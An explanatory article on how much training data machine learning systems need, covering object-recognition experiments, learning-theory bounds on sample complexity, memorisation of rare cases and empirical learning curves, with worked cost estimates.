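# How much data machine learning needs, and when too little data stops a product

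## What learning from examples means, and how data can run short

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, speech recognition, credit scoring and chatbots all use it. A *training example* is one item that a system learns from, such as a medical scan, a sentence or a recorded robot movement. Many training examples have a *label*, which is the correct answer for that item, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan. The number of examples a system needs varies enormously from task to task, and a company that cannot get enough may have no product.

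### Recognising a cup

Suppose a developer wants a system that can tell whether a photograph shows a cup. The developer collects two thousand photographs, half with a cup and half without, and labels each one. A computer represents a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the colour at each point. The system, these days usually a neural network, is a long formula that turns this grid into a score between 0 and 1. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them, which start at random values. The training program runs one photograph through the formula, compares the score with the label, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have brought the score closer to the label, and moves on to the next photograph. After enough passes through the collection, the scores match the labels.

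Matching the training examples proves very little, because a network with enough parameters can simply store the answers. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They replaced the true labels with random ones, which left nothing to learn. A network called Inception still matched the random labels on 100% of the training photographs. On new photographs it scored 9.78%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 100% on the training photographs and 85.75% on new ones.

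Developers hold some photographs back from training and test the system on those, because customers will use it on photographs that were not in the training data. Performing well on such new cases is called *generalisation*.

In the same experiments, a plainer type of network trained on the same correctly labelled photographs also reached 100% in training, but it scored only 52.39% on new ones, 33 points below Inception. Much of that gap comes from *prior assumptions*, meaning whatever is built into a learner, or already learned, before it sees examples of the task. Inception applies the same small pattern detectors all over the picture, so from the start it treats a handle on the left like a handle on the right. The plainer network has to learn that similarity from examples. Every learner needs some assumptions, because the training photographs alone do not determine the answer for a new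 one.

If the developer took all two thousand photographs in one kitchen, however, the held-back ones show that kitchen too, and a high score on them measures only how well the system works there. Users will photograph cups in offices and on beaches. This difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is used on is called *distribution shift*.

### How many pictures one word covers

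*Cups and glasses* (published online in 2008), a study of how children learn words, starts from the observation that the boundaries between categories like cup and glass are often vague, and tests the idea that children discover this only late. Two adults labelling the same handleless beaker may well disagree, so the developer needs a rule before labelling can begin.

Photographs of cups also vary in the cup's shape, the lighting, the angle and the background. With ten options for each, there would be 10,000 combinations, and the developer's thousand cup photographs would cover at most a tenth of them. In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) described an image of a single object by 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and texture. They allowed each setting 1,000 values, which gives 10^39 different images. They estimated that a person sees about 10^9 images a year. They concluded that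 datasets might never be large enough for the kind of neural networks then in use.

The count is fine, but the conclusion was too strong, because nearly all of those 10^39 images differ only slightly from some neighbour, and a learner that treats near-identical pictures alike doesn't need to see each one. People manage with their 10^9. Still, the combinations do multiply, and photographs are not spread evenly over them. Most show a mug standing upright on a table. An espresso cup seen from below, a cup half hidden in a dishwasher and a child's cup lying on its side in the grass are all rare. Together, such rare cases, known as the *long tail*, make up a sizeable share of what a system will encounter.

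Uneven coverage also lets networks learn shortcuts. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) notes that popular collections are so lopsided that networks can often predict an object's category even when the object has been removed from the picture. The same networks fail on objects in front of unusual backgrounds. Yuille and Liu give the example of early captioning systems whose training pictures showed giraffes only next to trees. When a picture showed a giraffe without a tree, the systems left the giraffe out of the caption. Similarly, a cup detector trained on kitchen photographs may rely mostly on the kitchen to detect a cup.

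*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested how changes in an object's setting and position affect image recognition. The team paid people to photograph household objects at home, randomly assigning each photograph one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. The collection's 313 categories include "mug", "drinking cup" and "plastic cup". Each category has 600 possible combinations of room, angle and rotation but only about 160 photographs, so even a collection built for variety misses most combinations. The team then tested six recognition systems that had learned from ImageNet, the standard collection of web photographs at the time. Accuracy dropped by 40–45% compared with the same categories in ImageNet. One of the six, ResNet-152, named the right object 29% of the time, while people managed about 95% in a preliminary check with seven annotators.

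The drop came fairly clearly from changes in room, rotation and camera angle. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst room, 20 between the best and worst rotation, and 15 between camera angles. When the team kept only the favourable settings, most of the lost accuracy came back. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, makes the fair objection that the headline figure comes from testing systems on whole cluttered scenes and not on the object alone. Isolating the object shrinks the drop substantially, but that mostly shifts the cause to the background, which is one of the things that vary.

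By 2025 the best systems had closed this gap. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model from Meta that learned from 5.4 billion captioned images and about 22 million videos. With no further training for either test, it scored 88.2% on the ObjectNet categories that ImageNet shares and 85.4% on ImageNet itself. The smallest version, whose image-reading part has about a twentieth as many parameters, still did worse on ObjectNet (71.9%) than on ImageNet (78.4%). The gap closed because the larger model had billions of pictures to learn from and was big enough to use them.

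### Three ways to run short

Those billions of pictures were available because people had put them online for their own reasons. Many tasks have no such supply, and what a company can do about that depends on why the data is missing.

Sometimes data is short because nobody recorded it. ImageNet and similar datasets came from sites such as Flickr, where people post the photographs they want to share, and few people want to share a picture of a mug upside down on a bathroom floor. Barbu and colleagues had to get 5,982 workers to produce such pictures, and still gave up on 52 kinds of object, including golf clubs, because too few homes contained them. In other cases the events themselves are scarce. A rare disease has few patients. *Breaking the data barrier*, a review of learning from small datasets (Rather, Kumar and Gandomi, 2024), notes that a firm that wants to automate one of its own internal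 processes may have only 100 relevant samples. In some of these cases a developer can pay for new recordings, but in others it can only wait for more data to accumulate.

Some data exists but is not available to everyone who needs it. *Proprietary data* is data that a company holds and can keep others from using. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites Bloomberg, the financial information company, which trained a language model on about 700 billion *tokens*, the words or pieces of words in which developers count text. Of these, 363 billion came from Bloomberg's own collection of financial text. A start-up without that archive is short of financial text, even though plenty exists. With patient records, the obstacle is often privacy, and even the hospital that holds them may not be free to use them as it likes. In such cases, a developer needs a contract or legal permission rather than more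 equipment for collecting data.

Other data is plentiful and available to the developer but has no labels. Anyone can label a picture of a cup, but marking the tumour on an MRI scan takes a specialist. Rather and colleagues name this lack of expertise, along with the labour of labelling things like crowded surveillance footage, as reasons good labels stay scarce. Developers can get labels more cheaply from crowd workers or search-engine results, but these are often coarse or wrong.

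### When a shortage stops a product

Whether a shortage of data stops a product depends on how much the task varies, how much error the users can bear, and how much each further example costs. (This is the reference's own way of ordering the evidence, not an established theory.) For a given learner, variation and tolerable error together determine how many examples the product needs. The shortage stops the product if those examples would cost more than it could ever earn back, or if they are not for sale at any price.

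ObjectNet happens to supply enough figures to work through a case. A photograph took about 1.5 minutes at $10 an hour, so 25 cents. The team threw away almost half of the photographs, many of them because workers without the object had photographed a screen. If the rejects cost the same as the rest, a usable photograph came to about 48 cents in wages. Barbu and colleagues then made an exception to their own rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of it:

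| ObjectNet photographs per category | Correct on new photographs | Approximate wages per category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | $0 |
| 8 | 39% | $4 |
| 16 | 45% | $8 |
| 64 | 50% | $31 |

A plot of error against the number of training examples is called a *learning curve*, and the table gives four points on one. The first eight photographs raised accuracy by ten points, and the last 48 raised it by five. An app that suggests tags for holiday pictures might be usable at 50% accuracy, since its users can delete a wrong tag, but a machine that handles crockery would not be. The curve also depends on the learner. This one comes from a 2016 network, and a learner with better prior assumptions starts at a much higher accuracy, as the Meta model did.

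How much a task varies is hard to judge from outside. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, took a mid-sized language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained it further on 30 specialised tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, using between 50 and 5,000 examples for each. Some tasks reached human level after a few dozen examples, while others needed thousands. The model's score before this extra training did not predict how many examples a task would need. The best predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.675, was whether the examples the model was least sure of pushed its parameters in the same direction or in conflicting ones. That fits the idea that mixed, irregular tasks need more data. The forecast requires only 32 labelled examples, so a company can estimate how many it needs before paying for thousands. However, Je and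 Raffel mainly chose tasks with at least 5,000 labelled examples available, so their sample probably leaves out the fields where data is scarcest.

Whether errors are tolerable depends on more than how often they occur. Rather and colleagues mention card fraud, where there may be one fraudulent payment for every 10,000 valid ones. A system that approves every payment is then right about 99.99% of the time but catches no fraud. The errors users can't tolerate tend to occur in rare cases, which have the fewest training examples. Those examples can also cost far more than 48 cents each, since some of the most useful ones for a self-driving car would be crashes.

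Until the late 2010s, a team with a new task typically built a labelled dataset for it and trained a system on that. Practice then moved to *pre-training*, in which a developer first trains one model on a large general collection, followed by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples of the task. By 2026 many teams skip even the smaller set and describe the task to a general model in words. Which products still run short of data is an open question, and recent tests suggest that the answer varies by task. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the systems from published papers on language tasks with a general model called Jev, which received instructions but no labels. Jev did as well as the original system on 12 of 46 test sets. Those 12 include all eight where the original had not learned from the task's own labels, but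 only four of the 38 where it had. Jev most often fell short because the task used a labelling convention that the label's name does not reveal, and only examples or a better instruction can supply that convention. On the subset of test sets where they tried it, fine-tuning an open model on just 500 labels closed a median 97% of the gap.

Results vary more widely on images. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on 54 classic vision tasks, and the best model averaged 65.2 out of 100. On a retinal image, a specialised network scored 97.5 and the best general model scored 18.8. The general models were at a disadvantage because they had to draw their answer with a program that could not read the image, while the specialised network worked directly on the pixels. Across all 54 tasks, though, the specialised and classical methods tested averaged only 24.6, even with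 the best one chosen for each task.

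## Mathematical results on how many examples a learner needs

Je and Raffel needed a trained model and 32 labelled examples to forecast how much data a task would take. Learning theory, a field between mathematics and computer science, tries to derive that amount from only a description of the task and the learner. Theorists call the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence its *sample complexity*. Their results explain well why one task can need a million times as many examples as another, but they are poor forecasts for a particular neural network and can be off by a factor of thousands.

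### Choosing from a finite list of rules

Suppose that instead of a photograph, the cup detector gets the answers to 30 yes/no questions about each object, such as whether it has a handle and whether it is hollow. A rule assigns "cup" or "not a cup" to every possible set of answers. The learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is always right, and it picks any candidate that agrees with all the training examples.

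Let |H| be the number of candidates, m the number of training examples, and ε (epsilon) the highest error rate that users can tolerate. A candidate is bad if its error rate is above ε. Deriving the bound takes four steps.

1. A bad candidate agrees with one randomly drawn example with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. It agrees with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
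3. There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with every example is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Adding up the separate chances can overstate the total but never understates it.
4. Let δ (delta) be the risk of a bad pick that the developer accepts. Requiring |H| × e^(−εm) ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives the number of examples that is enough:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

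Mohri's lecture slides, *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, give this proof and apply it to *conjunctions*, which are rules like "it has a handle, it is hollow and it is not made of paper". Each of the 30 facts must be true, must be false or doesn't matter, so there are 3^30 conjunctions, about 200 trillion. For 1% error and 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 3^30 is 33.0 and that of 1/0.05 is 3.0, so the bound is 36.0 divided by 0.01, or about 3,600 examples.

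So few examples can deal with 200 trillion candidates because each bad candidate has only about a 2.4 × 10^−16 chance of agreeing with all 3,600. Multiplying that by 200 trillion gives at most about a 5% chance that any bad candidate does so. The number of candidates enters the bound only through its logarithm, so doubling the number of facts to 60 raises the requirement to just 6,900 examples. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only about 390 more examples, but lowering the error rate to 0.1% takes ten times the data, or 36,000 examples.

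If the developer assumes nothing about what makes an object a cup, every possible rule has to be considered. Thirty yes/no facts have 2^30 possible sets of answers, about 1.07 billion, and a rule can label each set as a cup or not a cup, so there are 2^(1.07 billion) rules. The natural logarithm of that number is 744 million, and the bound comes to 74 billion examples, far more than the number of possible inputs.

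The 74 billion figure is an overestimate. If all inputs were equally common, a learner that stored the answer for each input it had seen and guessed on the rest would reach 1% error after about 4.2 billion random examples. That is still more than a million times the number needed for conjunctions.

Both figures assume that some candidate is perfect, which is rare in practice. Mohri covers the ordinary case with a second bound, in which ε is squared: m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²). This bound guarantees that every candidate's error on the training examples is within ε of its true error. For the conjunctions and a margin of one percentage point, the bound requires roughly 183,000 examples, about fifty times as many as before.

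### What the assumption buys

The developer who assumed from the start that a conjunction could define a cup needed billions fewer examples. That reduction is no use if the assumption is wrong. For example, a cup might be something that has a handle *or* is small and hollow. No conjunction can express that rule, and collecting more data won't change that.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) splits a learner's error into two parts. One is the error of the best rule on the list the learner chooses from, which depends only on how good the assumption behind the list was. The other is the *excess error*, which more data could remove and which grows with the size of the list. The book's example is a buyer learning to recognise tasty papayas from colour and hardness. Experience with other fruit suggests that the tasty ones fall in some middle range of both, so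 a rectangle on a chart of colour against hardness is a sensible kind of rule to try.

The *no-free-lunch theorem* rules out a learner that needs no such experience. For any learner with fewer training examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly, but on which the learner has at least a 1 in 7 chance of getting at least an eighth of cases wrong. In the cup example, this applies to every learner with fewer than 537 million examples.

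The proof uses 2m equally common inputs and considers every possible way of labelling them. The m training examples cover at most half of these inputs. For any input they leave out, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. The learner receives the same training examples under both, so it gives the same answer for that input, and that answer is wrong under one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is therefore wrong half the time on at least half of the inputs, an error of at least a quarter. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average. The 1 in 7 follows because an error rate that averages at least a quarter and can't exceed 1 must be an eighth or more at least a seventh of the time. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives the whole argument in a form that a computer can check line by line.

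It is easy to read too much into the theorem. Most of the labellings in its proof are pure noise, with no pattern linking one input to the next, and nobody builds products for tasks like that. General guarantees are also still possible. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that learning theory can still guarantee that a method will find nearly the best rule in whatever set the developer chose. The mathematics can't establish whether that set contains a good rule, because that depends on facts about the cups or papayas. Pre-training doesn't get around the theorem, because it still relies on assumptions, which the model picks up from other data instead of the developer writing them in by hand.

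### Infinite sets of rules and the VC dimension

Most learners choose from infinitely many rules. For example, "ripe if softer than a" is a different rule for every value of the cut-off a. The first bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so it is infinite here and therefore useless, even though a cut-off is easy to learn.

In 1970 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found the right measure to use in place of the length of the list. A set of rules *shatters* a group of inputs if, for every way of labelling the group, some rule in the set produces those labels. The *VC dimension* of the set is the size of the largest group it shatters. Some cut-offs label a single fruit ripe and others label it unripe, so cut-offs shatter a group of one. With two fruits, no cut-off labels the harder one ripe and the softer one unripe, so the VC dimension of cut-offs is 1.

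The VC dimension of rectangles on the papaya chart is 4. Given any five fruits, a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest also contains the fifth, so no rectangle can label only those four as tasty.

If d is the VC dimension and some rule in the set is perfect, the number of examples needed lies between two limits, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show:

C₁ × (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε and C₂ × (d × ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

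C₁ and C₂ are constants that are the same for all tasks. The upper limit is a guarantee like the earlier one. The lower limit means that no learner can guarantee the same error from fewer examples on every task of this kind. It follows from the no-free-lunch argument. If a set of rules shatters 2m inputs, every labelling of those inputs is possible, so labels for half of them give no information about the other half. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for a guarantee.

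Simple sets need few examples. Learning a cut-off takes at most ln(2/δ)/ε examples, which is 369 at 1% error and 95% confidence. The learner only needs one example from the 1% of cases just below the true cut-off and one from the 1% just above it. By the same kind of argument, Mohri gets (4/ε) × ln(4/δ) for rectangles, which is about 1,750 examples at the same error and confidence.

The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, which is one for a cut-off and four for the sides of a rectangle. But Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a family of rules built on a sine wave, with the frequency as its only parameter, whose VC dimension is infinite. With a high enough frequency, the wave can fit any labels on groups of any size. Counting a network's parameters is therefore an unreliable way to judge how much data it needs.

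### Many variables at once

Many products predict a quantity, such as the price of a used car, and the number of examples they need can grow enormously with the number of variables. Suppose the price depends on D variables, such as age, mileage and engine size, each scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the price changes only gradually with each variable. A natural method is to average the prices of similar cars.

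Let "similar" mean within a width h on every variable. With n cars spread evenly, about n × h^D of them are similar to the one in question. Averaging that many prices brings the squared error from random variation down to about 1/(n × h^D). But the similar cars are not identical, and their differences add a squared error of about h². A narrow width makes the first error large and a wide one makes the second large. The best compromise sets them equal, which gives h = n^(−1/(2+D)) and a squared error that shrinks as

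n^(−2/(2+D))

Stone proved in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982) that no method can improve on this rate if the function is known only to be smooth in this sense. At this rate, halving the squared error requires n to grow by a factor of 2^((2+D)/2).

| Variables (D) | Data needed to halve the squared error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 100 times |
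| 10 | 64 times | 1 million times |
| 20 | 2,048 times | 100 billion times |

In the worst case, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of variables, according to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024). Statisticians call this the *curse of dimensionality*.

Neural networks learn to recognize images with far less data than this rule would require. A CIFAR10 photograph, at 32 pixels by 32, contains 3,072 numbers, so under the rule, halving the error would multiply the data needed by a 463-digit number. The functions that networks learn from these photographs therefore can't be the hardest-to-learn smooth functions of 3,072 variables.

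A function can be easier to learn than the worst case in several ways. It may be much smoother. Stone's rate for a function of D variables with p derivatives is n^(−2p/(2p+D)), so a function of ten variables with five derivatives is no harder than a function of two variables with one. A function may also be built in small steps, combining a few variables at a time, then combining the results a few at a time, and so on. In *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, Kohler (2025) describes a result by Johannes Schmidt-Hieber that the rate for such functions depends on how many inputs each step takes, not on the total number of variables. With two inputs per step and one derivative, halving the error takes roughly 4 times the data, even for a function of a thousand variables.

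This is probably part of the reason deep networks work, since their layers also build up a result in steps. But the proof covers only the network of a certain shape that best fits the training data, and, as Kohler notes, nobody knows how to find that network in practice. Kohler's own theorem covers networks trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that developers use. Those networks come arbitrarily close to Stone's rate, which still depends on D.

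### Rare cases

Smoothness lets a learner apply the answer for one case to neighbouring cases, but some cases have no useful neighbours. For example, a cup detector that was never trained on a sippy cup with two handles and a spout may have no basis for recognising one. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) presents a model of learning built around such cases.

In the model, every category is a mixture of many kinds. Pictures of birds, for instance, show different species from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few kinds are common and very many are rare. The learner isn't given these frequencies in advance, and for a good share of the kinds it can't reliably predict the label until it has been trained on at least one example.

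The important quantity is then the chance that the next case belongs to a kind missing from the training data. A kind that makes up a fraction p of all cases is absent from n random examples with probability (1 − p)^n. It therefore contributes p × (1 − p)^n to this chance, and summing over all kinds gives the total.

Suppose there are 50,000 kinds of situation whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, a pattern common in text and image collections. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent as the first, and so on. The most common kind then makes up 8.8% of cases, and the rarest makes up about one in 570,000. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a tail of a million kinds.

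| Training examples | Chance that the next case is of an unseen kind, with 50,000 kinds | The same, with 1 million kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 37% | 51% |
| 50,000 | 17% | 35% |
| 500,000 | 2.4% | 20% |

After 50,000 examples, about 37,000 of the 50,000 kinds are still unseen. They are so rare that together they make up only 17% of cases, but that is far too many for a product that can't tolerate a 1% error rate. Getting that share down to 1% would take about 800,000 examples. With a million kinds, one case in five would still belong to an unseen kind after half a million examples. The number of rare kinds matters as much as the number of examples, and a company entering a new field usually doesn't know how many rare kinds there are.

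It can, however, estimate the chance of a surprise from its own data without knowing the number of kinds. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the number of examples. This works because a training example's kind is missing from all the other examples exactly when that kind appears once. Since the examples come in no particular order, the next case is in nearly the same position as any one of them. In the Zipf case with 50,000 examples, about 8,500 kinds appear once, which gives 17%, as in the table.

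Feldman uses the same case to explain why successful networks memorise so much. When a kind has appeared once, there is no way to tell whether it is unusual but likely to come up again, or so rare that it never will. On average, a kind that has appeared once in the 50,000 examples makes up about one case in 106,000, which is five times the frequency of the rarest kind, so storing its label helps often enough to be worthwhile. With ten equally common categories, the best possible learner is wrong about 15% of the time, because it must guess on the 17% of cases whose kind is new, and one guess in ten is right. Failing to store the labels of kinds that appeared only once adds about 7 percentage points to that error rate.

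Some evidence from real networks also links preventing memorisation to lower accuracy. Feldman cites experiments by Nicolas Papernot and others with a method that protects privacy by limiting how much any single example can affect the result, which also prevents memorisation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was 98%, compared with 99.2% for ordinary training. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was 82.7%, compared with 92.8%. This evidence is only suggestive, because such methods also add random noise, which can itself lower accuracy.

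*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) divides one-off examples into rare categories, unusual members of ordinary categories, and mistakes in the data. It criticizes existing work for grouping unusual examples with mistakes, since storing unusual examples helps but storing mistakes mostly does harm. Feldman does allow for wrong labels, and shows that storing a one-off label is still right as long as it is more likely to be correct than any alternative. To separate unusual examples from mistakes, a company needs somebody to look at the 8,500 one-off examples and decide which are errors.

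### Where the theory overshoots

The random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which Inception memorised meaningless labels, seriously weakened this kind of theory as an account of neural networks. The result also held for the larger photographs of ImageNet, where a larger version of the network matched 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR10, that is about 103,000 parameters, and the smaller Inception had 1.65 million.

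A set of rules that can fit any labels on the training photographs shatters them, or nearly does, so the VC bound gives no guarantee of good results on new photographs. Yet Inception did well on new photographs when trained on the true labels.

If each of Inception's 1.65 million parameters is a 32-bit number, there are 2^(52.8 million) possible settings. For an error of 14.25%, the finite-list bound then gives about 257 million photographs. Inception reached that error with 50,000, so the bound is too high by a factor of about 5,000.

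The traditional explanation for such successes was *regularisation*, meaning techniques that discourage a network from using its full flexibility. Zhang and colleagues trained a network called Inception with and without two of these techniques, random cropping of the photographs and a penalty on large parameters. It scored 89.05% on new photographs with both and 85.75% with neither. Regularisation helps, but clearly doesn't explain most of the result.

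These results are consistent with the theorems. The bounds hold for every possible task, including tasks with random labels, so a network flexible enough to fit random labels can't have a good worst-case guarantee, but it can still do well on the tasks people care about. The experiment shows that sample complexity depends on the task as well as the network, since only the labels changed.

Many parameter settings can fit the training data perfectly, which leaves the question of why training a network leads to one that also works on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues review the answers proposed so far, most of which start from the training method. In linear models, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, gradient descent provably converges to the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Mikhail Belkin proposes that training a network similarly produces the smoothest function that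 fits the data. This would also account for *double descent*, a pattern in which error on new data first falls as a model grows, rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. A larger model can fit the data perfectly in more ways, so its smoothest perfect fit is at least as smooth as a smaller model's.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a good objection to the newer accounts. In the older theory, "simple" described a small or inflexible set of rules, and theorems linked that kind of simplicity to good results on new cases. In the newer accounts, it describes a single function with small weights, a smooth shape or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this second kind, and whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. The preference for such functions is an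 assumption that they suit the world, or the dataset, and calling it Occam's razor makes it sound like a general principle of good method.

The most successful recent bounds, which measure how far one can compress a trained network, rely on the same assumption. They give meaningful numbers for real networks, but only where functions that fit the data are compressible. In Kohler's more traditional proof, the parameters stay small enough during training that the network never leaves a set of functions of limited complexity, so the older type of argument applies. The proof requires a special arrangement of many small networks side by side and a smooth function to learn.

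The dispute matters less than it might seem for estimating how much data a product needs. All sides agree that a learner needs fewer examples when it suits the task. None of them can calculate in advance how well a learner will suit a new task, so developers measure learning curves instead.

### Combining memorised rare cases

In Feldman's model, a learner does well on a rare kind of example only after seeing that kind. The model leaves out the ability to combine things learned separately, which could greatly reduce the need for data. Someone who has seen a sippy cup once, and has seen other things lying in grass, can easily recognize a sippy cup lying in grass. In the earlier cup example, the 10,000 combinations of shape, lighting, angle and background came from 40 options. A learner that could learn each option separately and combine them would need examples covering only those 40 options.

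In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) studied linear models trained on examples that each contain a few of many possible features, some common but most rare. They proved that a model that fits its training data perfectly can recover the effect of most rare features, even ones that appeared only once. It then makes good predictions for cases that combine several of these features in ways that never occurred in training.

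The proof first uses examples with only common features to determine the effects of those features. An example with one rare feature then determines that feature's effect, since the effects of everything else in it are already known. This requires that rare features mostly appear one at a time, so the theorem assumes that frequencies fall off faster than in Zipf's law. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a tail as heavy as Zipf's, errors rose. The 50,000-situation example above has that kind of tail, so the theorem does not apply to it.

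In one experiment, neural networks had to give the sum of the handwritten digits in three images. The 32,000 training examples contained the digit 0 more than 77,000 times, the digit 8 only 955 times, and the digit 9 even less often. Every test case contained at least one 9, mostly in combinations that had not occurred in training. Networks that processed each image separately and then combined the results did well. A network that took in all three images together, like the colour layers of a single picture, did much worse.

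A harder version added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets. Each character stood for a number and appeared in the training data exactly once. The test cases contained two of these characters. Lower values in the table are better, and the last column shows the results when a strong penalty on large parameters kept the networks from memorising.

| Network | Test loss with memorising | Test loss without memorising |
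|---|---|---|
| Separate images, results added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate images, results combined by a small network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All images processed together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The first two rows support Feldman, because one example each was enough, but only for networks that stored it. The network in the third row also memorised its training data but gained nothing from it. A design with separate channels for the three images made the difference, and the experimenters chose it because they knew how the task breaks down. A prior assumption again took the place of data. That assumption was easy to make for sums of digits, but the parts of a task like reading a scan or judging a contract are far less obvious. Zhou and colleagues also point out that memorising can harm such combinations, for instance when a rare feature happens to coincide with another feature or carries a wrong label.

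### When training and use differ

All the guarantees above require the training examples and the later cases to come from the same source, at the same frequencies. Zhou and colleagues relax this condition a little by testing new combinations of known parts. Otherwise the bounds give no protection against distribution shift. The first step of the first proof relies on training examples soon exposing any rule that is often wrong, but they can't expose a rule that is wrong only on cases the training data leaves out.

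Mohri's method for learning conjunctions starts with every possible requirement and removes those that some positive example violates. Suppose one of the 30 facts is "it is in a kitchen", and all the training photographs come from kitchens. Every cup in the data satisfies that requirement, so the method never removes it. The finished rule rejects every cup on a beach, however many kitchen photographs the method is given.

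Adding a few beach photographs to the training data would help, but might not be enough. Suppose beaches make up 0.1% of the training data and 20% of the cases in use. A rule with 1% error on data like the training data may be wrong about every beach photograph, and so wrong in 20% of the cases customers see. Because beaches are 200 times as common in use, the developer can guarantee customers 1% error only by reducing the error on data like the training data to 0.005%. The bound that gave 3,600 examples then gives about 719,000. A developer who knew about the beaches beforehand could instead photograph some cups there.

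The Good–Turing estimate has the same limitation. If fifty thousand kitchen photographs include hardly any kinds that appear only once, another kitchen photograph will probably be of a familiar kind, but we can't infer how many new kinds would appear in photographs of a beach.

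## Experiments that change the amount and variety of training data

To measure a learning curve, researchers keep the task, the learner and the test the same, change only the training data, and record the error each time.

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, measured how accuracy changed with the amount of training text while looking for ways to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. The task was to choose between words that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right word, so it needs no labeling by hand. This let them collect a billion words of training text, a thousand times more than anyone had used on the problem before. They trained four simple learners on growing portions of it and tested them on *Wall Street Journal* articles kept out of the training text. Each tenfold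 increase in text raised accuracy by a similar amount, and accuracy was still rising at a billion words. Letting three learners vote, a popular refinement, beat the best single learner on small amounts of text but lowered accuracy on the largest.

Banko and Brill suggested that their field put less effort into comparing algorithms on small collections and more into enlarging the collections. They admitted, though, that few tasks come with free labels. The important question for most products is how much each increase in data improves results.

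### Learning curves and their exponents

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured this for image recognition, speech recognition, translation and text prediction. The experiments, at the Chinese internet company Baidu, took roughly 50 years of processor time. The team trained networks on subsets of a large dataset, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best size of network for each subset. In all four fields, error followed a *power law* over most of the range:

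error ≈ A × m^(−α)

Here m is the number of training examples, A is a constant that depends on the task and the learner, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how steep the learning curve is. If some error would remain even with unlimited data, for example because some labels are wrong, the law describes only the error above that floor. Multiplying the data by k divides the error by k^α, so halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times the data.

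The bounds in the previous section correspond to an exponent of 1 when one of the candidate rules is perfect, and 0.5 when none is. The exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured were mostly much smaller:

| Task and measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Images: right category not among the top five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times as much |
| Images: top guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
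| Speech: wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation: wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

The last two rows report the *loss*, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the character or word that comes next. Nobody can predict every word of a text, so halving the loss may be impossible with any amount of data. Those rows mainly show how slowly the loss falls as training data is added.

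A small difference in the exponent greatly changes how much data a developer needs. At an exponent of 0.35, halving the excess error takes about 7 times the data, and at 0.1 it takes about 1,000 times. Suppose a product has an excess error of 8% after training on 10,000 examples, and its users will accept 1%, which requires three halvings. At 0.35 the developer needs 380 times the data, or 3.8 million examples, which would cost about $1.8 million at 48 cents each, the cost of a usable ObjectNet photograph. At 0.1 the developer needs about 10 trillion examples, which would cost $5 trillion.

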